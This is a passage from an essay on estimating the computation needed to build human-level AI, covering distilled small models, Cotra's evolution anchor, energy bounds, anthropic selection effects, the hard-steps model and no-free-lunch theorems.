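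*Learning to Learn a Language* (2026) offers some evidence that the ability to learn can exist separately from knowledge. It describes a model trained only on artificial data, with no human language. With its parameters fixed, the model then read Wikipedia in six languages, predicting each byte from the ones before it. Its predictions started at 8 bits per byte, equivalent to random guessing, and after a million bytes (roughly two novels in English) reached between 0.9 and 2.4, depending on the language. The model began with only a general ability to pick up patterns, though predicting text is still a long way from reasoning about it.

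### How fast models have shrunk

Patel's example of models shrinking was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight (downloadable) model with about 20 billion parameters, which he considers far better than the original GPT-4. OpenAI never published GPT-4's size, but he estimates that it had over a trillion parameters. A 50-fold reduction over the 29 months between the two releases means that the size needed for a given level of ability halved about every five months.

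Chaojun Xiao and colleagues measured this more systematically in 2024. For each new model, they worked out how many parameters a standard reference model would need to match its test scores, and divided that by the new model's actual number of parameters. The best ratio doubled about every three and a half months, a trend they named the "densing law". Both rates may be too high, because developers know the popular tests and some of the questions end up in the training data.

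The trend also can't continue forever on tests of factual knowledge. If passing a test takes 10^9 bits of knowledge and models can store 2 bits per parameter, a model needs at least 500 million parameters to pass without looking things up. Nobody knows of a similar minimum size for reasoning, and that is what Karpathy and Patel disagree about.

| | Size | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Best Parameter Golf entry | 16 MB | Predict web text at about 1.06 bits per byte |
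| Human genome | 775 MB | Grow a brain that can learn physics, given a cell and a childhood |
| nanochat, at two bytes per parameter | 1.1 GB | Hold an almost coherent conversation |
| gpt-oss-20b, at half a byte per parameter | 10 GB | Outperform the original GPT-4, in Patel's judgment |

The genome is about one-thirteenth the size of gpt-oss-20b, but the other three are trained systems, and the genome is better compared with training code. Nanochat's code is 320 kilobytes, far less than even the 83 megabytes of DNA under selection. This comparison doesn't show how much of those 83 megabytes makes people better learners than nanochat.

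### Small models with large teachers

Karpathy told Patel that almost every small model is "almost certainly distilled", meaning that it learned from a larger model's outputs. The software engineer Sean Goedecke explains that this works so well because a large model can supply the probability it gave to every possible next word, while ordinary text shows only the word that came next. A small model can therefore learn, for example, that "5" would have been nearly as good as "five". Large models can also rewrite messy web pages as clean lessons. In a 2024 post that Willison quotes, Karpathy concluded that models "have to first get larger before they can get smaller".

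A distilled model is good evidence about program length and the computation needed to run the program. If 10 gigabytes of parameters outperform GPT-4 on a single computer, then a trained system of that size and speed exists, however it was made. But the model is almost no evidence about the computation needed for training unless the total includes the computation used for its teacher. Developers can distill many small models from one teacher, but they have to train the teacher before they can distill the first.

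The lifetime anchor does not count the thinking done by a person's teachers, so it is hardly fair to count the computation used by a small model's teacher. It is fairer to compare learners that start from the same material. A child gets speech, books and lessons from people. The machine equivalent would be a small model that became generally capable using only text that no other model had written, rewritten or selected.

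The small systems trained without such a teacher are mostly narrow. TRM solves puzzles, and the Parameter Golf entries predict web text. Nanochat is the most general of them, but it only slightly outperforms GPT-2 after 12 hours of training, which used at most 3.5×10^20 FLOP. Even nanochat benefited indirectly from a large model, because its main training text comes from FineWeb-Edu, whose makers used ratings from a 70-billion-parameter model to help choose the pages.

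## How much computation evolution used

Evolution is a simple process that produced human intelligence. Organisms reproduce with small random changes, and the changes that help them reproduce become more common. If someone ran the same process on a computer for long enough, it should in principle produce something as capable as a person. Forecasters therefore treat the computation evolution used as an upper bound on the search cost of a human-level learning algorithm. (This assumes that a second run would succeed too, and our own existence can't settle that.)

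*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) distinguishes two arguments from evolution. The first is that intelligence can't be extremely hard to find if a blind process found it, so engineers should manage it by some method. The second is that engineers could copy evolution itself, using programs that mutate and compete, once computers are fast enough to do as much searching as nature did. The second argument depends on how much searching that was.

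### Counting neurons

Shulman and Bostrom start their estimate with the first nervous systems, less than a billion years ago, because engineers can run computers on electricity and don't need to reinvent the chemistry of living cells. This leaves out most of the organisms that have ever lived. About 5×10^30 bacteria and similar microbes are alive today, but only about 10^19 insects.

Shulman and Bostrom count neurons instead of animals because testing is usually the part of an artificial evolution that takes the most computation. A candidate brain may have to develop, learn and act before anyone can score it. A fruit fly has about 10^5 neurons, a honey bee just under 10^6, and many smaller insects perhaps only a few thousand. If every insect had as many as a fruit fly, a deliberately generous assumption, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiply this by ten to cover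 all other animals, for a total of 10^25. People hardly affect the total, since there were fewer than 10^7 of them before farming, with fewer than 10^18 neurons altogether.

They then estimate that a computer would need to run at 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s to replay a billion years of this in one year. A year has about 3×10^7 seconds, so the total is 3×10^38 to 3×10^51 FLOP.

The upper end follows from their inputs, but the lower end doesn't. The replay has to run a billion times faster than life did, so the required speed is

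10^25 neurons × 10^9 × (FLOP/s per neuron).

| How the computer models neurons | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed needed, FLOP/s | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| In groups, without simulating each one | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3×10^41 to 3×10^42 |
| One by one, very simply | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3×10^44 |
| With realistic electrical behavior | 1.2×10^6 | 10^40 | 4×10^47 |
| With each neuron divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^43 to 10^44 | 4×10^50 to 4×10^51 |

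The cheapest method takes two or three orders of magnitude less computation than the simple one, which makes the lowest speed 10^34 FLOP/s, a thousand times the published figure. (Subtracting the three orders of magnitude twice would give 10^31, so that may be what happened.)

The correction strengthens their conclusion that even a century of hardware progress wouldn't be enough. The fastest computer of the time performed 10^16 FLOP/s, and they expected a tenfold improvement every 6.7 years, or about 15 orders of magnitude in a century. That would just about reach 10^31 FLOP/s, and reaching 10^34 would take another 20 years.

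Even the corrected range covers ten orders of magnitude, entirely because we don't know how much detail a simulated neuron needs. At the top of the range, a human brain would need 10^21 FLOP/s, and Carlsmith gives less than a 10% chance that it needs more.

### Cotra's 10^41

The evolution anchor of 10^41 FLOP comes from Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, where "TAI" stands for transformative AI. She assumes that nervous systems appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds. To estimate the computation going on at any one time, she uses nematodes, the group of small worms that includes *C. elegans*. About 10^21 of them are alive, and she assumes that each performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, a little more than one for each of the 7,500 synapses in *C. elegans*. So

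10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s = 10^25 FLOP/s,

10^25 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 10^41 FLOP.

The roughly seven billion people alive today perform nearly as much, about 7×10^24 FLOP/s, assuming 10^15 each. But the human population was very small or nonexistent for almost all of this time, while the number of worms probably stayed about the same. Cotra concludes that the average ancestor was tiny and did very little computing.

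Cotra's calculation leaves out insects, which could matter more than worms. A honey bee has about 1,000 synapses per neuron. If other insects are similar and each synapse performs about one FLOP/s, Shulman and Bostrom's 10^24 insect neurons perform 10^27 FLOP/s. That is 100 times Cotra's figure for the worms and would raise the total to 10^43 FLOP. This estimate is probably too high, because most insects have smaller brains than a fruit fly, but Cotra says she hasn't investigated her inputs very thoroughly, and an error of one or two orders of magnitude wouldn't be surprising.

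On the other hand, very few of these worms were our ancestors. A nematode that lived 100 million years ago contributed nothing to the human genome, although it was part of the world in which our ancestors evolved. The total for the human line alone is much smaller. Assuming 10^7 individuals at a time since the split from chimpanzees about six million years ago, and a modern human brain for each of them,

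10^7 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 2×10^14 s = 2×10^36 FLOP,

or about 1/50,000 of the anchor. Early members of the line had smaller brains, so even this is generous. But it covers only the change from an ape to a person, and an engineer would have to start with something as good as an ape.

Cotra thinks there is about a 90% chance that around 10^41 FLOP would be enough to train transformative AI with the algorithms of 2020. She could think of several ways to improve on evolution but didn't lower the estimate to reflect them, partly because she had also left out things that could raise it. For example, the cells that came before neurons may have done important work, and simulating the DNA of the simplest animals might take more computation than simulating their few neurons. Kurian's *Computational capacity of life in relation to the universe* also points out that estimates based on neurons exclude every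 organism without them. Kurian's alternative estimate covers all eukaryotic life, including plants and fungi, but relies on a conjecture about quantum effects in protein fibers.

### The cost of a world to evolve in

Anyone who repeats evolution on a computer has to simulate some kind of environment as well as the animals' brains. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, objected that Cotra's total leaves out the computation needed to simulate the environment. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, collected this and other criticisms and tried to quantify each.

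Sempere suggests two existing simulations for comparison. The recommended hardware for the video game Minecraft performs about 5×10^11 FLOP/s, and a supercomputer that simulated the Earth's atmosphere had a top speed of about 4×10^13 FLOP/s. Running them for 10^16 seconds would take 5×10^27 and 4×10^29 FLOP, which is at most a few trillionths of Cotra's total. Simulating the atmosphere for that long would take less than 4×10^29 FLOP, because the supercomputer simulated a whole day in about 25 minutes.

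But this is the cost of one Minecraft game, or one weather model, for every animal on Earth. If each of the 10^21 worms needed a Minecraft-sized world of its own, the total would be

10^21 × 5×10^11 FLOP/s × 10^16 s = 5×10^48 FLOP.

As a middle case, suppose the environment gets as much computation as the brains, which only doubles the total. The Earth's surface is about 5×10^14 square meters, so each square meter gets 2×10^10 FLOP/s. A plot ten meters on each side gets about a fortieth of what an RTX 4090 graphics card can do. That might be enough for the scenery of a video game, but the plot would also contain about 200 million worms if the 10^21 worms were spread evenly over the planet.

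The blog Meandering Moose goes much further and estimates the computation needed to simulate individual atoms. It starts with 10^10 people made of 10^28 atoms each, multiplies by a million to include other life and the environment, and assumes one FLOP per atom per second. Over 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think one FLOP per atom is much too little, since atoms affect one another, but they also call the factor of a million arbitrary and doubt that every atom mattered.

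Shulman and Bostrom think a close copy of nature is unlikely to be the best environment for evolving intelligence. AI programs already develop in very abstract worlds, such as simple games, and an artificial world could reward reasoning much more directly than nature does. This seems right for the kind of search an engineer would run. AlphaZero's environment, for example, was a board and some rules, which took almost no computation to simulate.

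It is less helpful to anyone who wants a firm upper bound. The reason to trust evolution's total is that evolution worked, and nobody knows whether it would have worked in a simpler world. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to work out the least detailed world that would be enough, and made little progress. Jennifer Lin, another critic they discuss, says a rerun would also need bodies to connect brains to the world and a way to represent the huge variety of brain designs that evolution could try, but gives no figure for either.

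### Checking the total against sunlight

Ege Erdil, a researcher who has worked at Epoch AI, suggested an estimate that doesn't require counting animals. The Earth receives about 4×10^24 joules from the Sun each year, and Landauer's limit gives the most computation that this energy could pay for. Erdil starts with the limit at 3 kelvin, about the temperature of outer space, which allows about 10^47 bit erasures a year. He then reduces this for several reasons:

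- The Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which takes off two orders of magnitude.
- One FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures, which takes off two or three.
- Living things use far more energy than Landauer's minimum, which takes off four or five.
- Most of the sunlight had nothing to do with evolution, which takes off two or three.

This leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 in a billion years. Only the temperature correction comes directly from physics. The other corrections are rough guesses, and together they could change the estimate by three orders of magnitude.

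Ahuja and Schmidt tried to improve on this by using the human body's efficiency instead of Landauer's limit. Their spreadsheet, *Thermodynamic approaches to calculating the compute cost of evolution*, divides the available energy by the energy a person uses per FLOP, counting either the brain's energy alone or all the food the person eats. They reason that the average joule reaching the Earth powered less computing than the average joule used in a human brain, because most sunlight warms air, water and rock or is reflected into space.

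| Efficiency assumed | Low estimate | Best guess | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landauer's limit | 6×10^35 | 6×10^41 | 6×10^46 |
| Human brain | 2×10^36 | 9×10^37 | 6×10^40 |
| Whole human body | 2×10^35 | 2×10^37 | 2×10^40 |

The ceilings based on the brain and the body are both slightly below Cotra's 10^41, which looks like good support for her estimate. But all the sunlight of a billion years, used as efficiently as a brain that performs 5×10^13 FLOP per joule, would pay for

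4×10^24 × 10^9 × 5×10^13 = 2×10^47 FLOP.

That is about three million times Ahuja and Schmidt's ceiling for the brain, so they must have counted only a tiny part of the sunlight, presumably after reductions like Erdil's. Their ceiling is only as reliable as those reductions. It also covers only the computation that living things performed, and a computer might need much more energy to simulate a natural process than the process used.

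Energy is more useful for ruling out extreme estimates. At the brain's efficiency, Cotra's 10^25 FLOP/s would need 200 gigawatts, about one part in 600,000 of the sunlight reaching the Earth, so her number is physically possible. Shulman and Bostrom's highest figure implies 10^35 FLOP/s if the simulation ran at evolution's actual speed. At the same efficiency, this would need about 16,000 times all the sunlight reaching the Earth, so animals can't have done that much computing. The figure makes sense only as the computation needed to simulate neurons in great detail, which can be far more than the computation needed to do what they do, as in Byrnes's example of the pocket calculator.

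### What evolution spent on other things

Natural selection favors whatever helps an organism reproduce, which is often not intelligence. Shulman and Bostrom note that a bigger brain uses more energy and takes longer to mature, and that learning is of little use to an animal that will probably die young. Much of the selection on our ancestors acted on traits like the immune system, where parasites kept evolving ways around each new defense. Evolution also keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and it can get stuck with a design that no small change improves, even when a person might see a better one nearby.

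Cotra adds that the size of animal populations depends on how much food there is, not on how many animals an efficient search would need. A search with smaller populations could therefore use much less computation. In MacKay's model of sexual reproduction, the information gained per generation depends on the size of the genome but not on the number of animals. An engineer who could evolve the same abilities with 10^12 worms at a time instead of 10^21 would reduce the computation by nine orders of magnitude. Real evolution benefits from large populations because rare useful mutations appear sooner in them, so the actual reduction would be smaller.

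Survival is also a noisy test of intelligence, because a clever animal can still die in a flood. Engineers could give every candidate the same set of problems, starting with easy ones, and stop each test as soon as the result is clear. Shulman and Bostrom think a good test could take far fewer operations than simulating an animal's brain for its whole life.

Shulman and Bostrom say these savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude for all they know. That would reduce Cotra's total to 10^36, 10^31 or 10^16 FLOP. An RTX 4090 performs 10^16 FLOP in two minutes, so almost anyone could evolve a human-level program at home with the largest saving. Nobody could do it in the foreseeable future with the smallest. So we can infer very little from evolution's total about how much computation an efficient search would need, even if Cotra's estimate is exactly right.

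Some of the apparent waste may also have been useful. Competition with predators, prey and other members of the same species probably created much of the selection pressure for intelligence in our ancestors, and an engineer who removed it to save computation would need another source of that pressure.

### One signal per lifetime

Even when selection does favor intelligence, all it registers from an animal's millions of decisions is roughly how many offspring the animal left.

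Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, gets much more information from each test. Finding whether to raise or lower each parameter by changing them one at a time would take about one run of the network per parameter. Training software instead runs the network once, measures the error, and works backward through the calculation to find how much each parameter contributed to the error. By the standard approximation, this takes about as much computation as three runs. For GPT-3, which has about 10^11 parameters, that is about 30 billion times less computation than testing them one by one.

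Changing everything at random at once doesn't avoid the problem, because in a space with N dimensions, only about 1/√N of a random step's length points in the direction of fastest improvement. For GPT-3, that fraction is about three parts in a million.

Evolution is somewhat more efficient than that, because it changes genes instead of individual synapses, and sexual reproduction lets it work on many genes at once. Still, dividing Cotra's 10^41 FLOP by the 6.6×10^8 bits that the selected DNA can hold gives about 10^32 FLOP per bit. GPT-3 took 3×10^23 FLOP to train and, at two bits per parameter, can store about 3.5×10^11 bits of fact. That is about 10^12 FLOP per bit, or 10^20 times less than evolution used. The comparison overstates GPT-3's advantage, because many of its bits record trivia, while some of the bits in the genome help to build a brain that can learn.

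Marius Hobbhahn, another critic on Ahuja and Schmidt's list, considers evolutionary algorithms so inefficient that he would reduce the anchor's weight in Cotra's forecast from 10% to 3%. But gradient descent doesn't improve the learning algorithm itself, as Baum pointed out. Researchers still find better algorithms largely by trial and error, and each trial requires a training run. Gradient descent therefore trains a model with much less computation than evolution would, but it has a less direct effect on the computation needed to search for better algorithms.

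Evolution was still far better than a blind search. Shulman and Bostrom give Baum's count as 10^30 to 10^40 creatures. A blind search that tried one genome per creature could have covered every genome only up to about 100 to 133 bits long.

Palermo quotes Baum as explaining that hill climbing does so much better because the animal's success tests each change together with everything that change has to work with. Baum also thought evolution may have benefited from introns, stretches of DNA that interrupt genes. If introns lie between useful parts of a gene, sexual reproduction can exchange whole parts without cutting through them. This idea was somewhat controversial when he wrote.

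Baum counted a different set of creatures from Cotra. Dividing her 10^41 FLOP by his central estimate of 10^35 creatures gives a million FLOP each, less than two minutes of a nematode's activity, so most of the creatures he counted can't have had a nervous system.

### Compared with the largest training run

The largest known training run is that of xAI's Grok 4, at about 5×10^26 FLOP, according to Epoch AI. Dividing the evolution anchor by this gives

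10^41 / (5×10^26) = 2×10^14.

At Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP/s, the nervous systems of the past performed as much computation as that training run every 50 seconds.

Some of the best models of 2026 used less. In December, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reported a statement by Anthropic that most of the Claude models it released that year had used no more than 10^26 FLOP, including training after the initial text prediction. A commenter pointed out that Mythos and Fable, the company's most capable models, may still have used more, since the statement covered only "most" models.

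Epoch AI finds that the computation used to train the largest language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a training run would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 20 years, but the trend can't last that long on hardware like today's. At the 10^13 FLOP per joule of early 2025 chips, the run would need 10^28 joules, as much energy as the Earth receives from the Sun in 2,500 years. Even with chips 200 times more efficient, which is about as far as present technology might go, it would need more than 12 years' worth of that sunlight. Repeating evolution neuron by neuron is therefore not a practical way to build AI, and the anchor is useful only as a bound.

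The ratio also compares evolution's total, including every failed design, with only the final training run. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* explains that "training compute" usually means just that run. GPT-5's final run was smaller than GPT-4.5's, but its development probably took more computation once the experiments are included. OpenAI was projected to spend about $9 billion on computation for research and development in 2025. With H100s renting for roughly $3 an hour, that would buy up to 10^28 FLOP. Using this figure instead of the final run's reduces the ratio from 2×10^14 to about 10^13, and adding earlier years and other companies would reduce it further.

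A factor of 10^13 would still suggest that human research is a far better way to search than evolution. Cotra made a similar point in 2020 about AlphaStar, DeepMind's StarCraft II program. Its training took about 10^23 FLOP, which by her estimate is what evolution used in a hundredth of a second. If engineers were no better at searching than natural selection, AlphaStar should have been about as capable as the first tiny animals with neurons.

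But AI researchers started with what evolution had already produced. They had human brains to think with and to study, and AlphaStar began by imitating human players. Language models learn from text written by people who already had the abilities that evolution took so long to produce. So we can't use the ratio to work out how much computation it would take to find a human-level learner from scratch. It does show that engineers who start with the results of evolution can get systems that write software and prove theorems using a minute fraction of the computation evolution used.

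## Whether evolution's success shows that the search was easy

The 10^41 FLOP that evolution used is an upper bound on the computation the search needs only if a second run of evolution would probably succeed too. Moravec (1976), in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, gave an early version of the argument that engineers should be able to build what a blind process produced. He reasoned that we shouldn't expect to find a device in nature if it were too difficult for human technology to build. He used flight as an analogy. Birds, bats and insects had shown that flight was possible, and people far surpassed them within a few decades of the first airplanes.

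In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) reduces the argument to two premises: evolution produced human-level intelligence, and if evolution could do it, people can too, probably within centuries. He finds it plausible that evolution didn't need "an enormous amount of luck", though he accepts that someone could resist the argument by claiming it did.

### Every civilization finds that it evolved

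Shulman and Bostrom object that we can't infer from our own existence how much luck evolution needed to produce human-level intelligence. Whether such intelligence develops on one in ten planets with life or only one in 10^1000, everyone who wonders about the question lives on a planet where it developed. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only some worlds contain anyone to observe them.

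Most products of evolution don't have this problem. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, gives the example of sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would expect to live on a planet without it, so the existence of bats is good evidence that it isn't. But observers will always find intelligent life on their own planet, however hard it is to evolve.

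The computation a search needs depends heavily on how often planets produce intelligence. If one planet in ten does, simulating planets until one succeeds takes ten simulations on average, or about 10^42 FLOP. If one in 10^1000 does, the search could take as much as 10^1041 FLOP.

### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about what observers should infer from their own existence. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), each observer should reason like someone picked at random from a group called the reference class, such as all members of civilizations. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), they should also treat their existence as a reason to favor hypotheses on which many observers exist over hypotheses on which few do.

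Suppose the universe has a million planets with life, all civilizations are the same size, and we start by giving each of two hypotheses a 50% probability.

| | Easy evolution | Hard evolution |
|---|---|---|
| Planets that produce a civilization | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Number of civilizations | 100,000 | 10 |
| Civilizations that find they evolved | 100% | 100% |
| Probability under SSA | 50% | 50% |
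| Probability under SIA | 99.99% | 0.01% |

Under SSA, a randomly chosen observer is certain to come from a planet where intelligence evolved, whichever hypothesis is true, so the observation changes nothing. Under SIA, we multiply each probability by the number of observers, and easy evolution becomes 10,000 times as likely as hard evolution. (SSA leaves the odds alone only if the universe is large enough to contain somebody in both cases. If it were so small that hard evolution would probably have produced nobody, our existence would count against hard evolution under SSA too.)

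If hard evolution means that intelligence arises on only one planet in 10^1000, SIA favors easier evolution so strongly that hardly any evidence could outweigh it. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if everything else we knew made hard evolution a trillion trillion times more probable, a user of SIA should still risk ten billion dollars to win a cent by betting that it's false. They also point out that anyone who uses SIA and gives any chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us has to become certain that we live in one. Some philosophers accept such results, but it seems odd to settle a question about biology with almost no biological evidence.

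SIA doesn't favor the easiest possible evolution, either. If intelligence usually appeared quickly, there would be many civilizations but few that arose as late as ours. A few advanced civilizations could also fill most available computers with simulated people, in which case more civilizations would hardly increase the number of observers. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system.

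### Crows, elephants and octopuses

People who accept SSA have to look at the details of evolution. Our ancestors had to evolve whatever human intelligence requires, however unlikely it was, but our existence didn't require other animals to do the same. If only one civilization in a thousand shared its planet with an animal as clever as a crow, we would have had a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding such an animal on Earth.

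Several such animals exist. The last common ancestor of people and octopuses was a tiny worm that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses remember, use tools and communicate visually. Moravec describes a film in which an octopus tried many times to get a lobster out of a corked fishbowl, then wrapped three tentacles around the bowl and one around the cork, and pulled. Crows, whose ancestors separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools from sticks and leaves, and one captive crow bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food. The elephant line separated from ours about 100 million years ago. According to Moravec, elephants with bells around their necks have stuffed the bells with mud before sneaking out to steal bananas.

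Birds are a useful test because their brains lack the layered cortex of mammals. Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025) recounts a long dispute about whether birds and mammals inherited their advanced circuits from a common ancestor. In the 1960s Harvey Karten found that a region of the bird brain has circuits much like those of the mammalian cortex, and concluded that both groups had inherited them. Luis Puelles later found that this region and the cortex grow from different parts of the embryo, and concluded that the circuits evolved separately.

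Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, combined the two approaches by tracking when and where neurons form in chickens, geckos and mice. The finished circuits were very similar, but they developed at different times and in different orders and regions. Bastienne Zaremba and colleagues, in *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds*, compared the cells themselves. Birds, mammals and reptiles share most types of inhibitory neurons, which quiet other neurons. But outside the hippocampus, the excitatory types have diverged, so birds and mammals build similar circuits partly from different cells.

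These studies make it hard to believe that a lizardlike animal needed extraordinary luck to evolve into a chimpanzee or a crow, since such intelligence seems to have evolved twice. Octopuses extend the argument back to a wormlike ancestor, though their brains are so unlike ours that it is less clear whether they work in a similar way.

Luck that came before the lineages separated would have helped all of them. *Divergent structural trajectories for pallial regionalization within reptiles reveal conserved evolutionary blueprints* finds that the last common ancestor of reptiles, birds and mammals probably already had all the main subdivisions of the pallium. Similarly, eyes evolved many times, but always with proteins and control genes that the common ancestor already had. Shulman and Bostrom note that nervous systems evolved only once, so we can't rule out that early neurons, or some obscure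 feature of the worm, arose through extraordinary luck.

Crows and elephants may owe their intelligence to the same asteroid that people do. Some older fossil data suggest that maximum brain size relative to body size stopped increasing, or even fell, in the age of the dinosaurs, and began to increase again only after the impact 66 million years ago. If the dinosaurs had prevented greater intelligence from evolving, its later evolution in several lineages would show only that it was easy once the dinosaurs were gone. Octopuses could be an exception, since life in the sea need not have followed the same course, but their soft bodies leave little evidence of brain size. Engineers should depend less on this kind of luck, because they could change a simulated environment if progress stopped.

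### What the timing of evolution shows

In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter argued that intelligence is rare, based on how long it took to appear on Earth. The average time it takes to evolve could be anything from millions of years to far longer than the age of the universe, and there's no obvious reason for it to match the lifetime of the Sun. If the average were much shorter than the Sun's lifetime, we should have appeared much earlier. If it were much longer, intelligence would never evolve on most planets, and on the few where it did, it would often evolve late. We appeared late, so Carter preferred the longer time.

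His model has a small number of "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than the planet stays habitable. The chance of completing n of them within a time t is proportional to t^n. Carter's *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) shows that the planets that succeed do so, on average, after a fraction

n / (n + 1)

of their habitable period. Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and may stay habitable for another 1.1 billion, so people appeared about 80% of the way through, which is the average for four hard steps. With seven, only 21% of successful planets would have finished as early as Earth did. With 20, the share falls to about 1%, and with 100 to about 3 in 10 billion.

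But we can infer almost nothing from the timing about how hard each step was. Hanson, whom Shulman and Bostrom quote, compares the steps to five locks that someone must pick by trial and error within an hour. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, but we see only the attempts in which all five are opened in time. In a typical successful attempt, the three hardest locks take 0.25, 0.28 and 0.32 hours. Even a lock that took a million years on average would take about as long as these in a successful attempt.

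In *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in February 2025), Mills, Macalady and colleagues question whether there were any hard steps. They consider five popular candidates: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, multicellular animals and human beings. Each seems to have happened only once, but they suggest explanations other than luck. The first success may have taken up the available space and prevented later ones, or there may have been other successes that died out without leaving evidence. For example, biologists thought that complex cells had acquired the ancestors of chloroplasts only once, until they recognized a second case in a type of amoeba with just three known photosynthetic species. If those species had died out long ago, nobody would know about the second case.

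Mills and colleagues also suggest that a lack of oxygen delayed our arrival. People need at least 53% of today's oxygen level, and fire needs about 88%. The atmosphere reliably reached such levels only about 400 million years ago, after 91% of Earth's history. Perhaps intelligence evolved fairly soon after it became possible. On that view, people appeared only 27% of the way through the period when they could exist. Carter's formula gives about a 7% chance of completing two hard steps that early, and a 2% chance of completing three.

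They don't claim to have disproved the hard-steps model, and for most of the steps they show that luck wasn't needed, but not that it played no part. But Carter inferred hard steps from a coincidence he couldn't otherwise explain, and the history of oxygen explains it quite well.

### Between crows and people

No other living species has reached human-level intelligence, so convergent evolution can't rule out that the last step to it was very lucky. But the absence of a second species isn't strong evidence that it was, because humans occupied the niche of dominant tool user and may have driven close rivals such as the Neanderthals to extinction. If the first technological species usually does this, most civilizations will see no other species as intelligent as themselves on their planet, even if human-level intelligence evolves easily from the intelligence of a crow.

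The hard-steps model leaves room for only one very unlikely step in that period. Suppose there were four hard steps and becoming human was the last. The other three could have happened at any time in the previous 4.5 billion years, so the chance that any of them happened in the six million years since our line split from that of chimpanzees is about

3 × 6 million / 4.5 billion = 0.4%.

But nearly all the difficulty could lie in a single step. *Computation complexity of AGI design* describes a hypothetical case in which intelligence has an easy module, which natural selection improves gradually, and a hard module, which appeared by chance. Before the hard module appeared, a crude substitute would have done its job in a few situations, and the easy module would have evolved around that substitute.

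The hard module wouldn't have to be long. Luck of one in 10^1000 is equivalent to guessing

1,000 / log₁₀ 2 ≈ 3,300

random bits, or a little over 400 characters of code. So the short-program view could be right about the length of the missing program even if evolution had almost no chance of finding it. Engineers who understood what the module had to do might write it in an afternoon.

### How much of the upper bound survives

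Much of the luck that evolution may have needed is irrelevant to building AI. If the origin of life or of complex cells was extremely improbable, most planets have no nervous systems, but engineers wouldn't need to simulate those planets because they can start with a working computer.

A simulation also has no deadline. Suppose evolution needs four hard steps in a fixed order, each of which takes 100 habitable periods on average. The chance of completing all four within one period is about

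(1/100)^4 / (4 × 3 × 2 × 1) ≈ 4×10^-10,

or one planet in 2.4 billion. Simulating that many planets, with animals on them throughout, would take about 4×10^51 FLOP at Cotra's rate of 10^25 FLOP/s. But on a planet that stayed habitable forever, the four steps would take only 400 periods on average, or about 7×10^44 FLOP. This is still 7,000 times the evolution anchor, and it assumes that waiting always helps. Shulman and Bostrom warn that a poor design for a nervous system might appear first and keep better ones from evolving, in which case an engineer would have to go back and start again from an earlier point.

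The anchor allows for some bad luck in the step from apes to people. That step used so little of the total computation that someone who started with the equivalent of an ape could repeat it 50,000 times before reaching 10^41 FLOP.

The anchor is therefore a fairly good bound for getting from simple nervous systems to animals like crows, where evolution succeeded more than once. It is much less secure for the first nervous systems and for the last step to human intelligence, unless one accepts SIA. Shulman and Bostrom think the evidence from other animals and from timing gives the evolutionary argument perhaps moderate support under SSA. But Earth's history doesn't guarantee a limit, because no number of FLOP is certain to be enough if the first or last of these stages depended on luck.

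Moravec and Chalmers don't expect engineers to repeat evolution, so they don't need a guaranteed limit. If evolution found something by extraordinary luck, every human brain now contains it, and researchers can study it there without being lucky again.

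## Mathematical limits on learning with bounded computation

Brains and evolution show how much computation was enough to produce human-level ability. A proof that every learner needs at least a certain amount would also apply to programs nobody has thought of yet. Mathematicians have proved several limits on what any learner can do, but none comes close to giving a useful minimum amount of computation.

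### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert published in 1996, show that no learner beats any other on average over all possible worlds. Suppose a world is a rule that labels every string of ten bits "yes" or "no". There are 1,024 strings, so there are 2^1024 worlds. A learner is given the labels of 1,000 strings and has to guess the other 24. Whatever the given labels are, 2^24 worlds are consistent with them, and each remaining string is labeled "yes" in exactly half of those worlds. Every learner therefore gets 12 of the 24 right on average, even one that ignores the data.

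But in nearly all of these worlds, the labels look like coin flips. At most about one world in a million has a description even 20 bits shorter than the full list of labels. Micah Goldblum and colleagues argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that neural networks favor the same kind. A learner that prefers simple answers can do well on simple data even if it does badly in the other worlds.

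The theorems rule out a learner with no assumptions, but they don't require the assumptions to be long. "Prefer short descriptions," for example, takes very little code. Supporters of the knowledge view can still argue that children need much more specific assumptions to learn as quickly as they do, and the theorems don't settle that question.

### Limits from data

A learner can't get more out of its data than the data contain. Information theorists call this the data processing inequality:

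I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W),

where W is what the learner wants to know, X is the data, Y is the result of any computation on the data, and I is the number of bits that one thing reveals about another.

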